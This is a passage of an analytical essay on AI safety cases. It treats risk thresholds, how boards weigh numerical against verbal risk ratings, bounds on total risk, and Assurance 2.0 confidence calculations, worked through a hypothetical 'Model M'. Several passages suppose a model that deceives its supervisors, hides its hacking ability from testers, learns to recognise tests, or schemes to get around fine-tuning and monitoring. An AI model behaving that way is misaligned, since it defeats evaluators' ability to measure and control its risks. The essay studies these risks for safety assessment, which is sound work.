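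A board may give less weight to a deception risk rated only "low" than to a cyber risk with a numerical estimate. But if the section on deception includes a transcript in which the model lies to its supervisor and then hides the evidence, board members may remember the transcript long after they have forgotten the percentages. Whether they give too much weight to numbers or to vivid examples may therefore depend on how the developer writes about the risks that have no number. The same board could also worry too little about deception in a quiet year and too much in the month after a widely reported incident.

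Chang and colleagues also suggest that the effect may disappear or reverse when people find numbers distasteful, as they may in moral decisions. Some board members might feel that way about an estimate of how many people a product will kill.

### What readers think "low" and "unlikely" mean

Like the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion, US intelligence officials in 1951 misunderstood one another's words about probability. They warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

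The same person may also read a word differently in different contexts. *Eye-tracking evidence for fixation asymmetries in verbal and numerical quantifier processing* (Liu Holford, Juanchich and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which the meaning of "likely" depended on whether the forecast was for rain or snow. So even if the developer of Model M used "low" consistently, a reader might think a low risk of deception meant a different probability from a low risk of large-scale misuse.

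European drug regulators have tried defining the words used to describe risk. A "common" side effect is one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and a "rare" one affects between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, includes a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, patients who read "common" estimated the chance of the side effect at 34.2%, and those who read "rare" estimated 18.0%. Patients who saw the numerical equivalents gave average estimates of 8.1% and 2.1%, which are much closer to the truth, though 2.1% is still at least 20 times too high for a rare side effect.

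An official definition does little for a reader who doesn't see it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood the defined probability terms in reports by the UN's climate panel. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, but did better when the numerical range appeared next to the word. A developer could likewise write "low (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year)" every time, provided it has grounds for the range.

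This would help readers agree on what "low" means, but it might not correct the weight they give it. In the conference experiment, Chang and colleagues showed participants a key that matched each verbal rating to a score from 1 to 5, with "excellent" as 5 and "moderate" as 3. The number still shifted participants' choices by 17 percentage points.

Words can also make people more cautious. Liu Holford and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 148 students reading nutrition labels and 133 people reading weather forecasts. Participants spent longer looking at what the label or forecast was about when the quantity was given in words. They also chose protection against rain more often after a verbal forecast than after the equivalent numerical one. In an older gambling experiment that the paper cites, people tended to pick the gambles they were more likely to win when the probabilities were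 numerical, and those with larger prizes when the probabilities were verbal.

If the same holds for safety cases, a board that reads "a low risk of deception" may think harder about what deception could lead to than one that reads "a 1 in 10,000 risk". That could partly offset quantification fixation. But words also give the author more influence over the reader. In another study the paper cites, people were more likely to take a prenatal test after reading that there was "a moderate chance" of disease than after reading that there was "a high chance" of no disease. The framing made no such difference when the chances were given as equivalent numbers. A developer can exploit this by writing that its model is "very likely to be honest" instead of that it has "some chance of deceiving people".

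### When the measure replaces the goal

Numbers can also distort decisions long before a board is involved. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for managers' tendency to lose sight of a goal and act as though a measure of it were the goal itself. For example, a hospital might start measuring waiting times to improve care and end up regarding short waits as good care. Surrogation differs from gaming a target, where people know that the measure no longer reflects the goal.

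In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found experimentally that surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for, was weaker when participants' pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal than when it depended on one. A result about pay may not apply directly to AI safety, but developers also set targets for measures that stand in for something else. A team that wants an honest model may track how often the model deceives people in tests and come to treat a falling rate as honesty, even though the model may only have become better at recognizing tests.

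Using several measures would probably help here too, as long as evaluation awareness doesn't distort all of them. Logs of real use and interviews with staff who work with the model every day are less precise than tests, but they could show that the test results no longer track the model's honesty.

Surrogation is arguably worse than quantification fixation, because a board that treats a test result as the risk itself may think it has already dealt with deception. A board that only gives the number too much weight still knows that deception is a separate risk.

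### Would a safety board make the same mistake?

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who answered a two- or three-minute online survey for well under a dollar. A safety board has days or weeks to decide, can question the people who wrote the safety case, and is accountable for the outcome. Chang and colleagues did not recruit professional risk assessors or test anything like an AI safety case.

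A board also usually judges one system, while most of the participants compared two options. The closest match to a board's situation is a supplementary experiment in which 1,000 people saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it. For the expensive hotel, 72.4% said yes when the rating was given as a number, against 40.2% when the price was. For the cheap hotel, the shares were not clearly different, at 49.6% and 45.4%. The effect can therefore be large when people judge a single option, but it doesn't appear reliably.

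In one respect, a safety board may be more vulnerable to quantification fixation than someone booking a hotel. The developer's risk threshold is a number, so the board can compare the cyber estimate with it directly, which it can't do with a rating of "low". If comparison fluency causes quantification fixation, a numerical threshold should strengthen the fixation. This is only a prediction, because nobody in these experiments had to decide whether an option met a numerical limit.

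The bias can push a board towards approval or rejection, depending on the estimate. Model M's cyber estimate is well below the threshold, so a board that concentrates on it would be inclined to approve the model, even though the two unquantified risks could take the total over the limit. If the estimate were 1 to 4 in 1,000, the same bias would lead the board to reject the model, and it might then choose a competing model with a lower cyber risk but a higher risk of deception.

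Some evidence from professionals is more encouraging. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more willing to wait for further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, numbers made their overconfidence worse. The study compared numbers with words, so it supports quantifying a risk where possible, but it doesn't show what professionals do when one risk has a number and another has none.

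In a group, one member who insists on discussing deception may be enough to correct the balance, especially if that member can veto the release, as OpenAI has proposed for training runs. But a group can also put the burden of proof on whoever lacks a number, as managers did to the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Drawing on Chang and colleagues' work, Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises people who present a choice to stress the magnitude of whatever they can't quantify. For Model M, that would mean describing what serious deception could lead to, rather than writing only "low" in a table. But the developer writes the safety case and usually wants to release the model, so it has little incentive to make the unquantified risks vivid. An outside reviewer may be better suited to describing them.

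The promotion experiment would be easy to adapt for safety boards. Researchers could write one safety case in four versions, with numbers for cyber risk only, for deception only, for both or for neither, and give each version to a different group of professional reviewers. Any risk levels given in words would need definitions, so that every group had the same information. If the reviewers approved the model at the same rate in all four groups, boards could worry less about the format. If the two mixed versions led to different decisions, a developer could change the outcome by choosing which risk to quantify.

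## How far can the overall risk be known when some risks have no number?

The board deciding on Model M has to compare the total risk from three hazards with its threshold, but two of the hazards are rated only "low". If the developer states what range of probabilities "low" covers, the board can calculate the highest and lowest possible total, even without knowing how the hazards are related.

Suppose "low" means a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 for deception, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200 for large-scale misuse.

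### The highest and lowest possible total

The total is the probability that at least one of the three hazards occurs in a given year. It has a simple lower and upper limit:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one hazard) ≤ sum of the probabilities

The lower limit holds because any year with a harmful cyberattack is also a year with at least one hazard, so the overall risk can't be smaller than the risk of any single hazard. The two are equal if the other hazards occur only in years when the most likely one does. Hazards with a shared cause could come close to this, for example if a model hid its hacking skills from testers and criminals later used those skills. The upper limit, called the union bound, holds because adding the risks counts a year with two hazards twice. The sum is exact only if no two hazards occur in the same year.

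To get the full range for Model M, take the largest of the three lowest values and the sum of the three highest:

| Hazard | Lowest annual probability | Highest annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Deception | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Large-scale misuse | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| At least one | 0.0001 | 0.0154 |

The total could be anywhere from a tenth of the 0.001 threshold to more than 15 times the threshold. A better estimate of the cyber risk would barely narrow this range. Even if the developer established that the cyber risk was exactly 0.0002, the total would still lie between 0.0002 and 0.0152.

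Knowing how the hazards are related wouldn't help much either. If they were independent, the highest possible total would be 0.0153. For three hazards with exact probabilities, the upper limit on the total is at most three times the lower limit, so most of the 154-fold range here comes from the two "low" ratings. The decision depends on what "low" means, which the developer didn't define. If it meant between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for both hazards, the total would be at most 0.0006 and the developer could release the model.

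AI developers rarely explain how they would do this sum. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly use their safety frameworks to decide whether each risk is acceptable on its own, and that the criteria for judging the total risk are often absent or implicit. One obstacle they name is that some AI risks are harder to measure than others.

### Why a number can block a release but not justify one

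Suppose a careful study put Model M's cyber risk between 0.002 and 0.003. The total risk would then be at least 0.002, whatever "low" means, and the board could refuse the release without settling the argument about deception. A cyber risk of 0.0002 would not be enough to approve it, because the total could still be as high as 0.015 even if the cyber risk were zero. The board can therefore refuse a release when a single measured risk is above the threshold, but it cannot approve one based on a measured risk below the threshold without an upper limit on every other risk.

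Hazards that nobody has listed make the imbalance worse. Nuclear regulators call this problem completeness uncertainty. A fourth hazard could raise Model M's total but not lower it, so finding one would leave the lower limit valid but might make the upper limit too low.

Refusing on the basis of one number is sound only if, among other conditions, the number and the threshold refer to comparable harms. If the cyber figure counted every attack that cost $1 million and the threshold concerned events with 1,000 deaths, a high figure wouldn't show that the model had exceeded the threshold. Model M's developer avoided this by defining all three hazards by the same level of harm, which is harder to do in practice. The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the harms it covers include violations of rights such as human dignity and a fair trial. Gasiola,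 Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that regulators can reconcile this definition with protecting such rights by putting severity first. They also note that neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk.

The threshold also has to apply to harm caused, with no credit for harm prevented. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from established risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organization may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Model M's developer could argue that the model will help defenders stop more attacks than it helps criminals carry out. Ziosi and colleagues regard it as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a frontier model unacceptable overall. For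 Model M, a single risk above the threshold would be enough, because prevented harm is not subtracted from the total. A developer who wanted to subtract it would also need a number for the prevented attacks, which would probably be at least as hard to estimate.

Finally, the lower end of the estimate has to be trustworthy. Analysts often make pessimistic assumptions on purpose, as Murray and colleagues did when they left out safeguards. An estimate built only from such assumptions is an upper limit, so it can be above the threshold even when the real risk is not. The earlier figure of 13% a year for a biological attack is also an upper limit. It multiplies the 5% bound from 60 years without an attack by 2.62, the top of the biology trial's range for uplift, and the true probability could be close to zero. A cautious board would refuse the release whether the upper limit alone or a trustworthy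 lower limit was above the threshold. In the first case, better evidence might be enough to change its decision, but in the second, the developer has to make the model safer.

### When the estimate rests on a mistake

So far the cyber range has counted as correct, but the reasoning behind it could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report doesn't really give the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the probability that a decision-maker needs, they use this formula:

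P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the harm occurs, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "if". In their example, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

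For Model M, take a cyber estimate of 0.0002, a 95% chance that the argument is sound and a 0.01 chance of harm if it isn't:

P(X) = 0.0002 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00019 + 0.0005 = 0.00069

The result is about three and a half times the original estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the analysis had found no cyber risk, the result would be 0.0005. Ord and colleagues express this as a minimum: P(X) can't be lower than P(X | not A) × P(not A), however small the report's estimate is.

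Their main example is the safety of particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the US began operating, physicists calculated a chance below 2 in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival of natural particle collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had not survived. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number too small for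 any human argument to support reliably.

Estimates of AI risk are much less extreme, so allowing for mistakes in the argument changes them less, though it can still change a decision. The adjusted estimate depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of harm if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that we have "very little idea" what value to give it in the accelerator case. The next table shows Model M's cyber risk for three values of P(X | not A).

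| Chance of harm if the argument is unsound | Cyber risk if the argument is 95% likely to be sound | Cyber risk if it is 99% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00024 | 0.00021 |
| 0.01 | 0.00069 | 0.00030 |
| 0.1 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 |

In the middle column, the highest result is more than 20 times the lowest. A developer could choose 0.001 and a critic 0.1, and neither would have any data to support the choice, because the figure applies to the case where the analysis they both relied on has failed.

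Another objection to choosing a single figure is that "unsound" covers everything from a harmless rounding error to a whole type of attack that the analysts forgot. Ord and colleagues partly deal with this by splitting an argument into theory, model and calculations. For Model M, the theory might be that skill in hacking exercises predicts success in real attacks. The model would be the list of scenarios and steps, and the calculations would include the simulation code. Their example of a model failure is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers left out a reaction involving one type of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Splitting the argument up helps reviewers look for errors, but someone still has to guess how much harm each kind of error would do.

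A mistake could also mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. This happened with the collider, where the corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues accept this objection for ordinary probabilities but not for very small ones, which can rise much more than they can fall. That seems right for Model M too. If an unsound argument meant there was no cyber risk at all, the result would fall only from 0.0002 to 0.00019.

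A more practical worry is counting the same uncertainty twice. The developer's range of 1 to 4 in 10,000 already allows for some uncertainty, so the 5% chance of an unsound argument should cover only what the range leaves out. For example, the ranges in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues didn't account for sandbagging, so for an estimate like theirs the 5% should cover it.

Given these problems, the formula is better for checking a decision than for producing a final estimate. If the argument has a 95% chance of being sound, Model M's cyber risk alone reaches the threshold when the chance of harm given an unsound argument is about 1.6%. The board can discuss whether 1.6% is plausible without agreeing on a value. Ord and colleagues do something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the chance of a flaw in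 the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought nobody could assume without a substantial argument.

The formula also applies to the hazards described in words. Suppose the developer had a separate argument for each of Model M's three hazards, each 95% likely to be sound, with a 0.01 chance of harm if it wasn't. The probability of harm from each hazard would then be at least 0.0005. The sum would be at least 0.0015, so the developer couldn't use these arguments to show that the total was below 0.001, even if the conclusion of each was that there was no risk.

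With a second, independent argument for each hazard, also 95% likely to be sound, the chance that both were unsound would be 0.25%, and the minimum would fall from 0.0005 to 0.000025. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for working this way. Its arguments are that any black holes would decay, that stable ones would probably be harmless for another reason, and that even if both arguments failed, the survival of certain stars shows that the danger is small. Independence is harder to achieve for deception, because a model that is good at hiding its behaviour could defeat both alignment tests and monitoring.

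### Numerical thresholds for frontier AI

Model M's developer has at least set a threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They could base that level on a model's capabilities, its safeguards, estimates of risk or other factors.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for thresholds based on risk. Such a threshold might cap, in percentage points, the increase in the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they limit the harm people care about, but they are much harder to check. While risk estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Companies would use them to help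 set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those. A risk that nobody can estimate would therefore still be limited, through a limit on the model's capabilities.

This is a sensible compromise for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where ability is at least roughly linked to harm. It works less well for deception, because two models with the same ability to deceive may differ greatly in how often they do it.

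Koessler and colleagues also note that a threshold with a narrower scope has to be stricter, citing US limits for rocket launches as an example. The union bound shows why. If a developer applied Model M's threshold of 0.001 to each of ten hazards separately, it could meet all ten limits while the total risk was nearly 0.01. Koessler and colleagues also recommend a safety margin, setting the limit below the risk one would accept in case the estimates are wrong. The EU Code of Practice requires a margin too, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave it out. A margin can compensate for an error in an estimate but doesn't replace a missing estimate.

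Since 2024, work by Murray and colleagues has weakened the objection that AI risk is too hard to estimate, at least for cyberattacks. The objection is about as strong as before for deception. If developers set numerical thresholds wherever they can, they will probably have strict limits on cyber risk and vague limits on everything else.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that no developer expresses the risk it will tolerate as a product of severity and probability. xAI gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) but sets no tolerance for loss of control. Another developer declines to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it regards its capability levels for that risk as exploratory. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report that capability thresholds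 differ substantially between companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them or to tell when a model has crossed one. They warn of a race to the bottom unless the industry has common minimum thresholds.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line, as happened with Model M. To set thresholds for such risks, they recommend adding qualitative assessments of the possible impact, leaving an adequate margin and accepting thresholds that are "good, not perfect". When data are limited, they would err on the side of safety. For Model M, this presumably means paying most attention to the upper end of the range and refusing the release. The recommendation doesn't specify how wide a range has to be before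 the developer can ignore its upper end. Without some limit, a critic could block any model by proposing a wide enough range.

Thresholds also create an incentive to cheat. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may be tempted to produce low estimates, and Gasiola and colleagues say "risk hacking" could happen if developers choose their own method of calculation. The danger is greatest for the risks that are hardest to measure, because nobody can easily prove an invented number wrong. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a forum post that surveys the limits used in other industries, similarly warns against regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities". It prefers a requirement to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site with the same title as the Koessler paper, also cautions against copying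 the precise probability limits of aviation and nuclear power.

### When would more measurement change the decision?

A measurement is useful for a decision only if at least one possible result would change the choice. Further work on Model M's cyber risk could not change the board's choice. If the board refuses unless the developer shows that the total risk is below 0.001, even a cyber risk of zero would not be enough to show that. If the board approves unless someone shows that the total is above 0.001, the cyber risk would have to exceed 0.001 to change the decision, and the top of the developer's range is 0.0004.

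| What the developer learns | Lowest total | Highest total | Does it settle the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.0001 | 0.0154 | No |
| Cyber risk is exactly 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0152 | No |
| Deception is at most 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0056 | No |
| Large-scale misuse is at most 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0106 | No |
| Both are at most 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | Yes, approve |
| Deception is at least 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0154 | Yes, refuse |

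A release is justified only if the highest plausible values for deception and large-scale misuse add up to no more than 0.0006, so the developer needs evidence that both risks are low. Evidence that either risk alone exceeds 0.0006 is enough to justify a refusal.

The board can put a rough value on this information if it is willing to estimate how likely each result is. Suppose that for both unquantified risks, every tenfold step within the range is equally likely to contain the true value, and that the two values are independent. A perfect study of both risks would then have about a 35% chance of showing that the total was low enough, even with the cyber risk at the top of its range. If releasing the model were worth $100 million to the developer, that study would be worth up to about $35 million. On the same assumptions, a perfect study of the cyber risk alone would be worth nothing.

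A cyber study becomes more valuable once the other two risks have numbers. If it then showed that the cyber risk was exactly 0.0002, the other risks could total as much as 0.0008, and the chance of justifying a release would rise from 35% to about 41%. Developers who start with the risk that is easiest to measure may therefore be working in the wrong order. They might reply that they can't do the more useful study yet, and there is indeed no perfect study of deception.

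Research that checks the reasoning behind the cyber estimate can change the decision even when research that narrows the estimate's range can't. If a new test showed that Model M had been hiding some of its hacking ability, the true cyber risk might be far above 0.0004, and the board could refuse the release for that reason alone.

The developer can also lower the upper end of the range without more precise measurements. Releasing Model M only to a few hundred vetted customers and requiring human approval for its actions would leave fewer opportunities for deception and large-scale misuse to cause serious harm. The board would still need grounds for saying how far the upper end had fallen. The ranges for some risks would continue to span the threshold, and the board would need a rule for deciding in those cases, such as judging each option by its worst plausible outcome.

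### Where the safety effort goes

Koessler and colleagues list better allocation of safety resources as one benefit of risk thresholds. If a company estimates all its risks on the same scale, it can spend its next million dollars where that will reduce the total risk most. If it estimates only one risk on that scale, it can end up spending the money on that risk even when addressing another would reduce the total more.

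Suppose Model M's developer has two teams. One improves the cyber safeguards and reduces the highest plausible cyber risk from 0.0004 to 0.0001. The other works on honesty and reduces the highest plausible risk from deception from 0.01 to 0.005. The honesty team has lowered the highest plausible total risk by 0.005, about 17 times as much as the cyber team's 0.0003. But the cyber team can report a 75% reduction, while the honesty team can report only that its risk is still rated "low". A manager who sets budgets by reported progress would give next year's money to the cyber team.

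Quantification fixation and surrogation would both make this worse. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that risk scores can give a false sense of precision, especially when organizations use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. It is uncertain how far this describes real AI companies, because the evidence comes from arithmetic and from experiments on other subjects, not from records of what the companies spend.

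Some preference for the measured risk is also reasonable. The cyber team knows that its safeguards work, while the honesty team may have taught the model to pass honesty tests without making it more honest. A developer who moved the whole budget to reducing deception could achieve nothing. But the highest possible total is the same whether the developer neglected deception or tried and failed to reduce it, and no further spending on cyber safeguards can bring that total below 0.015 for Model M.

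## Can confidence in a mixed safety argument be calculated?

The adjusted figure for Model M's cyber risk, 0.00069, assumed a 95% chance that the developer's argument was sound. To calculate such a probability for a whole safety case, reviewers would have to combine their confidence in test results with their confidence in unquantified judgements.

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, includes rules for calculating confidence in a mixed safety argument. But in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. In their December 2025 report, they treat a numerical figure as a supplement to other checks.

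### Soundness before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, the numbers come last. Reviewers first check that each claim follows from the subclaims below it. If it follows only under some condition, the developer has to state that condition as a side-claim. For example, detecting an attack in one day, revising the safety case in five and taking the model offline in one adds up to seven days only if staff start each step as soon as the previous one ends.

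Reviewers also search for defeaters, and the developer has to answer each one or show that the remaining doubt poses very little risk. Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to count them. Ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable, but not 100. The aim is an argument so thorough that no credible new information would change the assessment. Reviewers estimate how confident they are in each part only after this work is done.

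A test result enters the argument as two claims. The first is what the testers measured, such as "the model was honest in all 3,000 tests", and the second is what this means for safety, such as "the model is honest in real use". Reviewers can usually be almost certain of the first claim, so most of the doubt concerns the second.

Reviewers judge how strong the evidence is by comparing how likely the result would be if the second claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If a dishonest model would pass the tests almost as often as an honest one, passing them is weak evidence of honesty, however many tests there were.

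Confidence in a claim is simple to calculate when the claim has one subclaim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, reviewers are 80% confident in the subclaim and 90% confident in the side-claim. They multiply these figures, and then multiply by 95% to allow for doubt about the inference, which gives 68.4% confidence in the conclusion (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95).

### The rules for combining confidence

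Most claims have several subclaims, and the right way to calculate confidence in a claim depends on why it has several. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend only the product of confidences and the sum of doubts. They now reserve them for special cases, because both give very low confidence for large arguments and mostly ignore the argument's structure. Their new report applies all the rules below to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

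| Rule | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts: add the doubts and subtract the total from 1 | All subclaims must be true, and they may be related in any way | 55% |
| Product of confidences: multiply the confidences | All subclaims must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain: multiply each confidence, assuming the earlier subclaims are true | The subclaims build on one another in sequence | 76.1% |
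| Weighted sum: multiply each confidence by its share of the total concern, then add | The subclaims cover separate hazards or situations | 86.5% |
| Maximum: take the highest confidence | Several pieces of evidence support one claim, and the strongest covers everything the others do | 90% |
| Product of doubts: multiply the doubts and subtract the result from 1 | Several independent pieces of evidence support one claim | 99.7% |

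The chain uses 89% and 95% for the second and third subclaims, because confidence in them is higher if the earlier ones are true. The weighted sum uses weights of 50%, 30% and 20%.

The results range from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of rule can matter more than the confidence figures. Reviewers have to choose the rule by judging how the subclaims are related, even when every subclaim has a number.

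Multiplying the doubts gives the highest confidence, but it assumes that the methods fail independently. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, leaving doubts of 5% and 10%. If the failures are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%, and confidence in the claim is 99.5%.

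If reviewers are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent enough, multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a second method adds little when its independence is in doubt.

The drop seems too large, though, if the only worry is that the two methods overlap. Even if they overlapped completely, testing would still provide 95% confidence. Overall confidence would then be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The lower figure makes more sense if a false side-claim would mean the two methods together were inadequate.

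Independence is especially doubtful for deception, since one model could get past both alignment tests and monitoring. If tests give 95% confidence and monitoring gives 90%, multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, while using only the higher confidence leaves 5%. Reviewers may have little evidence for choosing between the two rules.

### What the rules give for Model M

Suppose reviewers are 99% confident that Model M's cyber risk is acceptably low, 70% confident for deception and 80% confident for large-scale misuse. To use the weighted sum, they also have to decide how much of the total concern belongs to each hazard. They choose 20% for cyber misuse, 50% for deception and 30% for large-scale misuse:

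0.20 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.788

Overall confidence is 78.8%. If further cyber tests raised confidence about cyber risk from 99% to 99.9%, overall confidence would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. Raising confidence about deception from 70% to 80% would add five percentage points.

The weights are judgements about the unmeasured risks. Reviewers need some idea of how large the risk from deception is before they can give it two and a half times the weight of cyber misuse, and the developer could not estimate that risk. With weights of 90%, 5% and 5%, the same evidence would give a confidence of 96.6%.

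The weighted sum is also a doubtful choice of rule here. It averages over situations that don't overlap, so it suits questions such as how likely the system is to cope with whichever situation arises. In their own two-hazard example, Bloomfield and Rushby add a third category for cases where both hazards occur together. Model M's weights don't account for such cases.

More importantly, the board needs all three claims to be true. The chance of that can't be higher than 70%, the confidence in the least certain claim, so 78.8% is too high. The product of confidences gives 55.4% if the claims are independent, and the sum of doubts gives a minimum of 49% however they are related. The chance that all three are true therefore lies between 49% and 70%.

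The board can still use these figures to check a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same formula as Ord and colleagues for turning confidence into risk. Suppose Model M's total risk is 0.0005 a year if all three claims are true and 0.01 if any is false. The board would need about 95% confidence that all three are true to bring the overall risk down to the 0.001 threshold. Even the 78.8% from the weighted sum gives a risk of 0.0025, so the board would refuse the release without settling which rule is right. But a developer who persuaded the board to accept both the weighted sum and the 90/5/5 weights would get the release approved.

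### A cyber argument with seven parts

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of the cyber template, before Bloomfield and Rushby published their newer rules. They chose the claim that a developer would detect a novel attack and take its model offline within seven days. Seven parts of the argument for this claim need a confidence figure: three steps from evidence to a claim, and four side-claims.

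Barrett and colleagues filled in illustrative confidence figures between 60% and 90%. The product of confidences was 17%. The sum of doubts was 150%, and subtracting it from 100% gave a negative confidence, which they rounded up to zero.

They then calculated how confident reviewers would need to be in each part to be 95% confident in the overall claim. If every part had the same confidence, the figure would be about 99.3% under either rule. With 50 parts, it would be about 99.9%. One of the claims is that the developer will take the model offline within a day once the safety case no longer holds. Being 99.3% confident in this would mean expecting the developer to fail less than once in 140 such cases, even though withdrawing the model could cost it a great deal of money. It's hard to see what evidence could support that expectation.

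The newer rules don't improve the result for this example. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated it by multiplying the confidences for detection (48%), revision (81%) and removal (56%), which gives about 22%. They concluded that the product is exact here, because each step depends on the success of the one before. Their figure is higher than 17% only because it leaves out the side-claim about delays between the steps. A low figure is reasonable for a plan that can fail at several steps, each this uncertain.

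A more awkward problem is that these two rules penalize thoroughness. Each time a developer states a previously unstated condition, calculated confidence falls, even though the argument has become clearer. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers adjust the result upwards to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### Language models as the experts

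Barrett and colleagues had no time to recruit human experts, so they estimated the seven probabilities by running a Delphi study with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. They set up 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

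Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes and all posted after the model's training data ended. The simulated experts were better calibrated than the human forecasters, although the humans sometimes had more than six months of extra information. The simulated experts also tended to avoid extreme probabilities. They were more likely to be wrong on questions where they disagreed more, though this pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

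This result is promising, but it comes from one small set of general questions. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, because forecasts that all stay close to the average can still be well calibrated.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the simulated experts about eight defeaters from the cyber template. The experts gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 71% that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and 67% that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down. They gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure ten times changed the answers little. But all 50 experts were copies of one model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people.

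Barrett and colleagues also used confidence figures to decide which doubts to investigate first. In their example, evidence that past novel attacks had gone unnoticed for weeks weakened the detection claim, while evidence that managers might ignore the shutdown protocol weakened the removal claim. Overall confidence would rise from 17% to 25% if the first doubt proved groundless, but only to 20% if the second did. The first doubt also seemed more likely to be justified and easier to investigate, so they ranked it first. This comparison can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe the 17% figure.

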